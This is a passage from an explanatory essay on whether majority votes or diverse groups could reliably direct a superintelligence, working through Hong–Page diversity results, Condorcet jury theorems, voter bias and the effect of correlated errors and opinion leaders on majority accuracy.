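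This theorem is as contrived as the original, and Romaniega doesn't claim that it has social content. For every unsolved point, even his ability group has someone who can improve on it. But one bad move by one member is enough to reverse the ranking, and Landemore assumes that such moves never persist when she claims that deliberation eliminates bad contributions. Romaniega also notes that under Hong and Page's assumptions, a large random group always agrees unanimously on the best solution. Landemore accepts that deliberation rarely ends in unanimity, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

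### Simulations with other assumptions

Thompson reproduced the simulation result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median random group. Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the result. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues consider Thompson's claim refuted because some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

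Both findings can be right, because they use different measures of diversity. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which compares lists position by position. It counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both solvers try the same three step sizes. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of their paper, Grim and colleagues built groups that repeated as few step sizes as possible, and these did beat random groups. Groups benefit from coverage, meaning the number of different step sizes their members try between them.

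Grim and colleagues also doubt that the "best" solvers in the original model are experts. When the values on the circle are random, nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But a solver's score on one random circle barely predicts its score on another (the correlation is 0.16), so the best are mostly lucky. By contrast, a real expert on fuel efficiency should do well on next year's cars too. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, likewise criticise applying the model to the choice between democracy and rule by experts.

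Grim and colleagues made the circle smoother to get something closer to expertise. They assigned random values only to scattered points and drew slopes between them, so neighbouring solutions had similar values. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89. Once the scattered points averaged more than about four steps apart, the nine best solvers narrowly beat nine random ones (0.760 to 0.756 in one case).

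Other changes favoured diversity again. With scattered points about eight steps apart, the random group regained its lead when solvers could use step sizes up to 24 instead of 12. Increasing the group size also helped the random solvers. When all members searched at once and then continued from the best point anyone had found, the best groups of nine were mixed, with three or four experts.

Ryota Sakai reviewed such models in 2020, drawing on 352 articles, and Landemore and Sakai have since widened the search to 2,662 records. They conclude that the models generally support including more people, but that experts should gain power as a problem becomes more predictable, which is a real concession from Landemore's side. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and is more sceptical. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and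 Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. The sceptical verdict seems right for politics, because many models that share the same artificial search problem can agree with each other without being much evidence about parliaments.

For votes, as opposed to searches, Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, derived an exchange rate between diversity and competence. Each voter copies an outside opinion leader with probability π, and otherwise uses a private judgement that favours the correct option over any wrong one by an average margin of Δ. A more diverse group is one that copies less. Reducing π by ε does at least as much for the group's guaranteed accuracy as raising Δ by λ if

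ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δ)

With Δ = 0.4 and π = 0.1, cutting the copying rate by about 0.064 helps as much as adding 0.1 to the margin. But diversity here means only less copying, not a wider range of ideas.

### Directing a superintelligence

The diversity prediction theorem helps a controller who has to estimate a single number with a true value, such as how many lives a vaccine would save. But if the superintelligence can estimate the number, averaging in people's guesses could easily make its answer worse. Choosing the system's goals is a different kind of task because it involves questions of value, and people dispute whether those have true answers.

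Averaging can also fail when there are several good answers. If half the controllers want to steer left around a rock and half want to steer right, the average course hits the rock.

The algebra has one use that doesn't require a true answer, because θ can be any number, including the policy a citizen would like best. Suppose a citizen wants 10 and dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from 10. If three would-be rulers want 8, 12 and 16, this citizen is better off with their average, which has a squared distance of 4, than with a lottery that puts one of them in charge, which has an expected squared distance of 14.67. The same holds for every citizen with such preferences, whatever policy they want. This gives some support to the damping claim, but only for policies that can be averaged.

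Hong and Page's theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote. With only two options, their third assumption requires that somebody moves from the worse option to the better one. That person finds the best option from any starting point, which contradicts the second assumption. So the theorem can't strengthen Condorcet's theorem when an electorate votes on one irreversible change.

It fits better at an earlier stage, when people are drafting or examining a plan. At that stage it's enough for one person to notice a flaw and for the rest to recognise it once they see it, whereas in a vote most people have to be right. A varied panel might well catch something that a board of similar people would miss, and the simulations give some reason to include experts too.

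Such a panel needs to include every relevant way of thinking, but it can do that without including everyone. If one person in 1,000 has the insight that matters, a random panel of 1,000 will miss it about 37% of the time, and a panel of 5,000 less than 1% of the time. Full participation would also be hard to organise, since millions of people can't take turns improving one plan. *Representation in models of epistemic democracy*, by Grim, Bramson, Page and colleagues, notes that both this model and Condorcet's assume that everyone takes part directly, which is not how representative government works.

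The hardest assumption to meet is that members recognise an improvement when somebody shows it to them. Hong and Page's solvers all value solutions in the same way, and they can check a solution before adopting it. Engineers testing a battery can do roughly the same, but people deciding what a superintelligence should do with the world can't try out an irreversible change first, and they may disagree about what would count as better.

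A shared standard may not always be necessary. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* describes a model in which scientists with different standards do better, under certain conditions, than scientists who share one. But suppose one controller sees replacing human bodies with machines as progress and another sees it as a catastrophe. Each will undo the other's changes, as in Romaniega's deadlock, and a group with more varied values will contain more such pairs.

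## Is there a correct answer, and would voters be better than chance at finding it?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct and that the average voter is more likely than not to choose it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund acknowledges doubts about both assumptions. Some people wonder whether political questions have correct answers. Even if correct answers exist, it isn't obvious that a mass electorate would be good at finding them.

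Jury theorems require one option to be correct before anyone votes. If "correct" meant "whatever the majority chooses", every majority would be right, and a large one couldn't be more reliable than a small one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard of correctness can come from logic, facts about the world or moral norms, as long as it doesn't depend on who votes, how they deliberate or which rule combines their votes.

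### Factual questions, value questions and mixtures

Suppose a superintelligence proposes to end malaria by releasing engineered mosquitoes. Whether the plan would work within ten years is a factual question with a correct answer. But the evidence available beforehand may not settle the question, and in that case no electorate can find the answer reliably.

Whether the future should contain trillions of digital minds is a question of value, and so is how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's pleasure. Most of a controller's decisions would probably involve questions of both value and fact. For example, whether to release a drug that triples human lifespans depends partly on its side effects and partly on whether a society with very few young people is a good one.

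Voters can be better than chance on each part of a mixed question and still be worse than chance on the whole. Suppose a plan would work and its result would be good. Each voter judges the first point correctly with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.6, independently, and votes yes only if convinced of both. Each voter therefore votes yes with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so a large electorate will almost certainly reject a plan it should accept. If the electorate voted on each point separately, the majority would almost certainly be right on both.

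The encyclopedia calls these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures, and explains that which one does better depends on what people are competent to judge. In this example, the electorate in the single vote would reject bad plans as well as good ones. That kind of incompetence is fairly safe if the status quo is tolerable, but not if the plan is the only way to avert a disaster.

The wording of a ballot can also affect whether voters report a preference or make a judgement that could be true or false. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the British referendum of 2016 as an example. Voters could have been asked whether they prefer to stay in the European Union, which is a question about preference, or whether membership is better for the United Kingdom, which calls for a judgement. The actual question was what the country "should" do, which voters could read either way.

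### What could make an answer about values correct

If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, a value question has the same form as a factual one, and Condorcet's theorem applies to it. But voters' competence is hard to measure, because we can check moral judgements only against other moral judgements, not against an outcome as we do with weather forecasts. Many past societies accepted slavery, so if moral facts exist, large numbers of people in them were wrong about the same thing at the same time.

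Jury theorems don't require moral facts of this independent kind. The encyclopedia points out that a society's own standard would also work, provided the society constructed it before the decision.

One such standard is what most people would want if they had more information and more time to think. A vote today is then a prediction of what they would want, and it can be right or wrong. This works only if reflection would lead to a definite result, and there may not be one if people would reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. If a superintelligence chose the arguments, it might largely determine the result.

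In *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, James Hawthorne treats the correct option as the one that best promotes the public good. He shows that a large majority is very likely to choose well by this standard if voters use their own best judgement and are, on average, slightly better than chance. This result is useful where people roughly agree about what the public good is. If one voter thinks it includes the welfare of digital minds and another thinks it doesn't, they are answering different questions.

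### A different correct option for each voter

A third approach replaces the single correct option with a personal one for each voter, such as the option that serves that voter's interests. Each voter tries to identify their own correct option, and the collectively correct option is the one that is correct for most voters. The encyclopedia traces jury theorems of this kind to Nicholas Miller (1986) and to Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2016).

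Suppose a superintelligence could run the economy in either of two ways. Plan A is better for 60% of people and plan B for the other 40%. People aren't sure which group they are in, but each judges correctly with probability 0.6. Plan A gets votes from members of the larger group who judge correctly and members of the smaller group who judge wrongly:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

With 101 voters, plan A wins about two thirds of the time. With 1,001 it wins about 90% of the time, and with 10,001 almost always. A single ruler chosen at random, also acting for personal benefit, would choose plan A 52% of the time. So large groups do better than small ones even though nobody is trying to find the common good.

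In general, if the larger group exceeds half the population by *a*, and each person's chance of judging correctly exceeds one half by *b*, plan A's expected share of the vote is ½ + 2*ab*. Since *a* and *b* are usually small, and their product is smaller still, these theorems need much larger electorates than Condorcet's. Under his theorem, if 101 voters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority has a 0.98 chance.

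The calculation assumes that both groups understand their interests equally well. If members of the larger group judge correctly with probability 0.55 and members of the smaller group with probability 0.9, plan A's share of the vote is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the minority wins. This could easily happen in a vote about a superintelligence, since the people who own AI companies probably know better than most how a proposal would affect them.

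Even when the theorem applies, it only establishes that the majority's interest wins. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, plan A makes 60 better off by 1 unit each and 40 worse off by 10 units each. The gains total 60 and the losses 400, but a large electorate will still choose plan A almost every time, and by the theorem's standard it will be correct. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes a town where 80% of people are Catholic and 10% are Muslim. If the town votes on whether the Muslims may buy land for a mosque, the Muslims will probably lose, even if everyone judges their own interests accurately.

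Another standard counts how much each person gains or loses. The encyclopedia describes a theorem by Marcus Pivato (2016) that can be read this way, where the correct option is the one with the largest total value for everybody. Plan B is correct under that standard, but voters have to report how much they stand to gain or lose, and they can't do that on a yes-or-no ballot.

The correct option can also change with the electorate. If plan B is better for everyone in a neighbouring country, giving those people a vote may make B the correct answer. Future generations and animals have no vote, so their interests don't affect what counts as correct, though a superintelligence might affect them more than it affects anyone now alive.

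Many real decisions combine shared and conflicting interests. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) models an election in which one option is better for everybody in some circumstances, while in others voters disagree about which is better. Nobody knows which circumstances hold, and each voter has only a private clue. The paper identifies conditions under which the probability that a majority decides correctly does not approach 1 as the electorate grows. A vote can therefore miss even an option that would benefit everyone, because some voters are guarding against the possibility that their interests conflict.

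### Ignorance and bias

Suppose a question does have a correct answer. A voter who knows nothing about it and tosses a coin is right half the time, whichever option is correct. Ignorance alone therefore gives a competence of one half, and an electorate of such voters is no more likely to be right than any one of them.

Adding a few informed voters changes this, an effect called the miracle of aggregation. If 500 people in an electorate of 10,000 know the answer and the other 9,500 toss coins, the correct option has an expected lead of 500 votes. The random votes nearly cancel, leaving a typical imbalance of about 97 (the square root of 9,500), so the correct option loses less than once in a million elections. In an electorate of a million, it would be enough for 1% of voters to be informed.

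But uninformed people don't usually toss coins. They may favour the first option on the ballot, or the one that sounds less frightening. If their mistakes lean the wrong way, even slightly, they can outweigh the informed voters. When 5% of voters know the answer, the other 95% need a competence above about 0.474. At 0.47, average competence is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.4965

and an electorate of a million is almost certain to choose wrongly. Random mistakes by 95% of the electorate do no harm, while a bias of three percentage points among the same people decides the election.

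The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters are biased about economics. He argued that, compared with economists, the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, overvalues preserving jobs, and is too pessimistic about the economy.

He attributes these errors to the tiny chance that one vote decides an election. A shopper with a false belief about a car can end up with a bad car, but one voter's false belief about trade almost never changes the outcome, so the voter can hold whichever belief feels best. This applies equally to a vote on a superintelligence, however high the stakes, because each of 100 million voters would still have very little influence over the result.

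Critics of Caplan can object that he assumes the economists are right. That assumption is reasonable for questions economists have studied for two centuries, but it is harder to make for superintelligence, where experts disagree with one another and many work for companies that would profit from a particular answer. If experts and the public disagree about superintelligence, we can't tell from the disagreement which group is biased.

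*The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) gives reasons for both confidence and doubt about poorly informed voters. They may choose sensibly by relying on simple cues. But if they all take their cues from the same misleading source, they can be wrong much more than half the time, even though it can seem hard for people who know nothing to do worse than chance.

Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a theoretical argument against persistent bias. A voter who learned that they were usually wrong could reverse every judgement and become usually right. This seems unrealistic, and the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega, the critic of Hong and Page's theorem, explains why in an earlier paper, *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho 2021). Such voters would first have to realise that they do worse than a coin toss, but experiments generally find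 that people are overconfident. They would then have to vote for the option they believe to be wrong.

### How the options are framed

Estlund objects that voters' competence also depends on how the ballot divides the possibilities into options. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge. Each option covers many designs, with different numbers of lanes, lights and plants. A voter who is better than chance at this choice might be worse than chance at choosing between one exact design and every other bridge.

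Suppose there are ten detailed plans for a superintelligence, five that change the world permanently and five that don't. Each voter picks the best plan with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.08. If the best plan is a permanent change, each voter favours permanent change with probability 0.28 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.60, so a large electorate voting on whether to make a permanent change gets the answer right. But if the vote is between plan 1 and something else, and plan 1 is best, each voter supports it with probability only 0.28, so a large electorate almost certainly rejects it.

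Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem arises only when one option is much more specific than the other, and that overall competence can stay high. That is true here. If each plan is equally likely to be best, the voter is right about 86% of the time, because "something else" is usually correct. But a large electorate would always reject plan 1, even when it was the best plan, and would still be right 90% of the time. Ballots about a superintelligence might often set one detailed proposal against everything else.

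### How likely is competence?

Romaniega Sancho asks how probable Condorcet's conclusion is before we have any evidence about voters. He treats each person's competence as a random draw from a distribution with a mean of one half, such as one in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under this assumption, he proves that, with probability 1, the majority's reliability does not approach certainty as the electorate grows.

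The reason is that good and bad voters nearly offset each other. With this distribution, the correct option's expected lead is typically about 0.58√*n*, positive or negative, while chance in the voting itself moves the lead by about 0.82√*n*. Both grow at the same rate, so neither comes to dominate as the electorate grows. In about two thirds of large electorates drawn this way, the majority is right between 25% and 75% of the time. Reliability almost surely tends to 1 only when the distribution's mean is above one half.

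The result depends on drawing each voter's competence separately. People in one society go to similar schools and read similar news, so if one of them is worse than chance on a question, others probably are too. Romaniega Sancho himself notes that if everyone has the same unknown competence, and every value is equally likely, Condorcet's conclusion holds with probability one half. A large electorate is then about equally likely to be almost always right or almost always wrong. This assumption is more realistic, but under either one we need evidence that voters are competent before relying on the theorem.

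Evidence of voters' competence also has to concern the right kind of question. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) shows that whether the competence premise is justified depends on the notion of probability one uses. People may be right about most yes-or-no questions but wrong about most questions where the evidence is misleading. If the evidence for a decision about a superintelligence is misleading, the decision belongs to both classes, and a good record on yes-or-no questions in general is weak evidence that voters will get it right.

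### Polls about AI and the size of majorities

No electorate has directed a superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect. Polls about today's AI are mixed, as Masley points out. For most of the things people use it for, more say it helps than hurts, yet Americans also think it is more likely to make society worse. These opinions could both be right, since a product can serve its users and still harm other people, so the polls don't show whether the respondents are competent. The polls also cover only current products, and judging those is different from deciding what an obedient superintelligence should do.

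Masley warns against treating majority opinion as the correct values for AI, citing a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably. He allows that some respondents may not have known who Davis was, in which case the poll measured ignorance more than values. He adds that a model built to match the median American's views would give uncertain answers about evolution. Evolution is a factual question, and the evidence has been public for over a century, so plenty of evidence doesn't by itself make an electorate competent.

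A large majority may seem more trustworthy than a narrow one, but Goodin and Estlund warn that near-unanimity can be a bad sign. They infer voters' competence from vote shares. If 70% vote for an option, competence is either 0.70 or 0.30, depending on whether the majority was right, and people inclined to trust their fellow citizens will find 0.70 easier to believe. After a vote of 50.1% to 49.9%, the choice is between 0.501 and 0.499, and even trusting people may hesitate. But in 1964, about 98% of the US senators who voted backed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam. It is hard to believe that senators are right 98% of the time on any subject. Goodin and Estlund think it more plausible that they all relied on the same source, President Johnson's fabrications.

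## What happens to the theorems when people make the same mistakes?

The senators who relied on President Johnson's account in 1964 would have made the same mistake in a secret ballot, because secrecy doesn't remove the common causes of votes. Misleading evidence is one such cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the concepts and methods that people share, and even heat or noise that makes everyone judge worse.

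Suppose an electorate votes on whether a superintelligence should release a vaccine that spreads from person to person. Everyone relies on the same safety trial, and nobody discusses the question or sees anyone else's ballot. The trial has an 80% chance of supporting the right decision, in which case each voter is right with probability 0.7. If it supports the wrong one, each voter is right with probability 0.4.

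A single voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. If we learn that one voter, Anna, was right, the probability that the trial was sound rises from 0.8 to 0.875, so the probability that another voter, Ben, is right rises to 0.66. If we learn that Anna was wrong, Ben's probability of being right falls to 0.60. So their votes are not independent, even though they have never met.

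### The average of correlated errors

The cost of shared mistakes is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose *n* people estimate a number, each person's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The covariance of two errors, which is the average product of their deviations from the mean, is then ρσ². The variance of the sum of all the errors consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Averaging divides this by *n*²:

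variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]

If ρ is zero, the variance of the group's average is σ²/*n*. If ρ is positive, the variance falls toward ρσ² as the group grows, but never below it. The same limit applies when a group averages its wishes instead of its estimates. A constant bias *b* that everyone shares adds *b*² to the expected squared error, which for a very large group's average is about *b*² + ρσ².

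Setting the variance equal to that of an independent group gives the effective number of voters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When ρ is positive, this never exceeds 1/ρ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and applies it to teams of AI systems.

| Error correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000,000 people |
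|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

A million voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as about five independent voters. At that correlation, going from ten voters to a million adds the equivalent of less than one and a half independent voters.

### Majorities that share misleading evidence

For majority votes, the effective number is only a rough guide. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the share of correct votes as normally distributed, with variance *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the effective number. To apply this to the vaccine vote, we need ρ. When a common cause raises or lowers everyone's competence together, ρ is the variance of that competence divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average competence. Here ρ is 0.0144 / 0.2304 = 0.0625, so even a huge electorate has an effective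 number of only 16. Under the approximation, the majority is then right about 88% of the time.

The true figure for a huge electorate is 80%, because its majority is right exactly when the trial is sound.

Now suppose the trial misleads 40% of the time, but people are right with probability 0.9 when it is sound. One voter is right 70% of the time and a huge electorate only 60%. (The approximation gives 79%.) This is how the two electorates do at different sizes:

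| Trial misleads | Competence if sound / misleading | 1 voter | 3 | 11 | 31 | 101 | Huge group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.7 / 0.4 | 64% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% of the time | 0.9 / 0.4 | 70% | 72% | 70% | 65% | 61% | 60% |

In the top row, groups of around thirty do slightly better than huge ones. When the trial is misleading, the majority in a small group is still sometimes right by luck, but this is less likely in a larger group. In the bottom row, the effect is large enough to refute the accuracy claim, because groups of three do best and a nation does worse than one citizen picked at random.

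### Dietrich and List's jury

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) incorporates this problem into a jury theorem. Condorcet's model fits a jury in which each new member brings independent evidence, such as a view of the crime scene from a different angle. Real jurors all see the same evidence in court, and the law usually forbids them to use anything else. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene, every juror will hear the same misleading evidence.

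In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. They define a juror's competence as the probability that the juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would. They assume that this probability exceeds one half for every possible body of evidence, and that jurors' readings are independent once the evidence is fixed. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal reading approaches one. The majority's chance of being correct therefore approaches the chance that the evidence, ideally read, points to the truth.

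Suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time and each juror reads it ideally 80% of the time. One juror is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74), and a huge jury is right 90% of the time. If each juror instead reads the evidence ideally 95% of the time, one juror is right 86% of the time, but the huge jury is still right 90% of the time.

If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous guilty verdict from an enormous jury makes guilt only 90% likely in this example, however many jurors there are. A court that wants 95% certainty could therefore never convict on the votes alone, but in Condorcet's model a large enough lead in votes would always be sufficient.

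Unlike jurors, voters are legally free to look for their own evidence. The encyclopedia considers an example of this kind, in which many doctors each run a separate test on the same patient. It calls this perhaps the only possible case for infallible crowds, but describes the required independence as implausible. The tests may share a defect, for example, if one factory made them all.

An electorate probably falls somewhere between the doctors and the jury. Suppose voters divide equally among three independent news sources, each right 80% of the time, and believe whatever they read. A huge electorate is then right whenever at least two sources are, which happens 89.6% of the time, so it is only as reliable as a jury of three independent people who are each right 80% of the time.

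### How much correlation a majority can stand

Correlation between votes does not always impose a ceiling on a majority's accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reports that Krishna Ladha worked out in 1992 how competence and dependence together determine whether a majority still beats its average member. A condition of this kind can be derived from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which says that the chance of a random quantity falling at least *d* below its mean is at most *V* / (*V* + *d*²), where *V* is its variance.

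For a very large group, the share of correct votes has variance *V* = ρ*p*(1 − *p*), and the majority is wrong if the share lands *d* = *p* − ½ below its mean. The majority is at least as reliable as one voter if this cap is no higher than 1 − *p*, which works out as

ρ ≤ [(*p* − ½) / *p*]²

The condition allows a correlation of up to 0.08 at a competence of 0.7, 0.028 at 0.6, and only 0.0004 at 0.51. So the electorates with the least competent voters, which most need large numbers, can tolerate the least correlation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The first vaccine electorate violates it, with a correlation of 0.0625 against a limit of 0.048, and still does better than a single voter.

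Ladha also showed that negative correlation helps. Suppose three voters are each right two thirds of the time, and on every question exactly one of them is wrong. The majority is always right, whereas three independent voters with the same competence would be right 74% of the time. Ladha connected his results to free speech. If a society permits only a few schools of thought, the followers of each will make the same mistakes, while rival schools may make mistakes that offset each other.

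Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010, as Braha and de Aguiar report, that competence and pairwise correlation alone don't determine how accurate a majority is. In the vaccine vote, the average competence would still be 0.64 and the correlation 0.0625 if voters' competence were 0.76 half the time and 0.52 the other half. But the majority of a huge electorate would then be almost always right, instead of 80% of the time, because even the worse evidence leaves voters slightly better than a coin toss. Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that if shared causes of error can push voters below chance, the majority's error rate never falls to zero, however large the electorate. Otherwise, shared causes only slow the error rate's fall toward zero.

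The damage also depends on how many people a common cause of error reaches. Suppose 100 million people belong to separate circles of 101 friends, with a correlation of 0.5 within each circle and none between circles. Each person's errors are linked to those of 100 others, so the effective number of independent voters is 100 million divided by 1 + 100 × 0.5, or about two million. This agrees with Marcus Pivato's general proof (2017) that a large electorate can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. By this measure, friends do little damage by persuading each other compared with what a misleading report can do if it reaches the whole country.

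### Opinion leaders

Many models of dependence use the kind of opinion leader described earlier, whom each voter copies with probability π. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translated this influence into a correlation. Two votes are linked only if both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability π². If the leader has the same competence as the voters, the covariance is therefore π²*p*(1 − *p*), and dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) gives

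ρ = π²

Even a small correlation between votes can remove the advantage of a large group. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a 60% chance of judging correctly, and each voter copies the leader one time in five. The correlation between voters is only 0.04. But when the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and judging correctly, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be wrong whenever the leader is. The majority is therefore right only 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone.

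A majority of these voters can outvote a mistaken leader only if (1 − π) × 0.6 exceeds one half, so π must be below one sixth and ρ below about 0.028. Chebyshev's inequality gives the same limit. Below it, a large enough electorate is almost always right, though it may have to be very large.

Copying a more competent leader can make each voter more likely to be right but the majority less likely to be. Suppose the leader is right 90% of the time, and voters who would be right 60% of the time on their own copy the leader 30% of the time. Each voter is then right 69% of the time. But when the leader is wrong, only 42% of them vote correctly, so the majority in a huge electorate is right 90% of the time, whereas it would almost always be right if everyone ignored the leader.

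*Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund 1994) argues that voters can influence one another and still be independent in the sense the jury theorem requires. The theorem requires only that learning that one voter is correct doesn't change the probability that another is, and this can be true even when both defer to the same leader. Estlund thinks critics have been too quick to conclude that influence destroys independence. The philosopher John Rawls, for instance, had doubted that the theorem applied to citizens, because discussion shapes everybody's views.

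His example has a leader who is right 80% of the time and doesn't vote, and two voters who each agree with the leader 60% of the time. These are the probabilities of the possible outcomes:

| | Both voters right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each voter is right with probability 0.6, and both are right with probability 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36. This equals 0.6 × 0.6, so the votes are independent. Estlund compares these voters with two who ignore the leader and have a competence of 0.55. Deference therefore raises each voter's competence from 0.55 to 0.6 while leaving their errors independent.

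He concedes that this doesn't work for blind deference. If a newspaper is right 70% of the time, a reader who votes with its editorials seven times out of ten, and chooses the seven no better than at random, is right only 58% of the time. By Estlund's rule, the reader would have to be right at least 70% of the time, which means knowing something about when the newspaper is wrong. The voters in Karge's model copy blindly, so their errors are correlated.

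Estlund's example works for two voters but doesn't extend to a large electorate. Each of his voters is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% when the leader is wrong. The expected share of correct votes therefore changes with the leader, and this alone gives the share a variance of 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0025, however many people vote. If the votes of *n* such people were independent, the variance would be 0.24/*n*, which is less than 0.0025 when *n* is more than 96, so some votes in an electorate that large must be correlated. Estlund is right that influence and independence are logically compatible, but a leader whose mistakes lower everyone's chances of being right will make errors correlated in any large crowd.

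### The tension between independence and competence

We can recover independence by holding the common causes fixed. If we consider only the cases in which the vaccine trial was sound, learning that Anna was right doesn't change the probability that Ben was right. The conditional jury theorem builds on this idea. Its premises are that, given the relevant facts, whatever they turn out to be, the votes are independent and all voters have the same competence, which is above one half. If these premises hold, larger groups are more reliable, and their reliability tends to 1 as they grow.

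The theorem works well when votes are linked only through the correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that guilt may be easier to recognise than innocence, or the reverse. Suppose jurors are right with probability 0.9 when the defendant is guilty and 0.6 when the defendant is innocent, and guilt and innocence are equally likely. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.12, nearly twice that of the first vaccine electorate. But a huge jury is still almost certain to be right, because its members are better than chance in both cases.

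The difficulty comes when we ask which facts to hold fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann's answer is a dilemma:

| Facts held fixed | Are votes independent? | Is competence above one half in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Implausible | Plausible, if voters are alike |
| The correct answer | Implausible | Plausible, if voters are alike |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

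Once we fix all the common causes, in some cases an innocent defendant will look exactly like the murderer on the security footage, and most jurors will get those cases wrong. One can invent problems where both premises hold, but in realistic problems, the facts that make one premise believable usually make the other false.

No jury theorem follows from the two plausible entries, independence from the bottom row and average competence from the top row. The second vaccine electorate satisfies both, since its votes are independent once the trial is fixed and its average competence is 0.7, yet it becomes less accurate as it grows beyond three people.

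### What the competence-sensitive theorem keeps

Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the dilemma with their competence-sensitive jury theorem. It still assumes that votes are conditionally independent once all their common causes are held fixed, and adds the earlier premise that a competence of ½ + ε is at least as frequent as one of ½ − ε, for every ε. It also assumes that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. Under these assumptions, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that competence is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half. If the evidence is good 70% of the time, misleading 20% of the time and useless otherwise, the limit is 75%.

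Larger groups do better because of the same swap of labels. Their loss in reliability on each difficult problem equals their gain on the matching easy one, so any unmatched easy problems raise their overall reliability.

The premise requires more than that people be competent most of the time. The first vaccine electorate is competent 80% of the time, but it violates the premise because its competence is sometimes 0.4 and never 0.6. If we lower its competence on misleading trials from 0.4 to 0.3, the premise holds. A single voter is then right only 62% of the time, but reliability rises steadily with group size to 80%, instead of peaking at around thirty voters. So the premise can fail because people partly see through misleading evidence. When it fails for the first electorate, the largest groups are only about two percentage points less reliable than groups at the peak, but for the second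 vaccine electorate, with competences of 0.9 and 0.4, the difference is more than twelve points.

The premise is easiest to defend when each person reads all evidence with the same skill, as in the simplest version of Dietrich and List's model. Someone who reads the evidence ideally with probability 0.8 has a competence of 0.8 when the evidence is sound and 0.2 when it misleads. The premise holds as long as the evidence is sound at least half the time. Nobody has faced decisions about a superintelligence before, so it is hard to know whether the evidence would be sound even that often.

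If the premise does hold, a weaker claim about accuracy still follows. A large group chosen from equally competent people will usually do better than a small one, but the quality of the evidence they share limits how accurate the group can be. People need better evidence to raise that limit, and discussion may help them get it. Although discussion seems to threaten independence in Condorcet's theorem, the competence-sensitive theorem counts whatever people tell each other as part of the problem they face, and ideally discussion makes all of them more competent.

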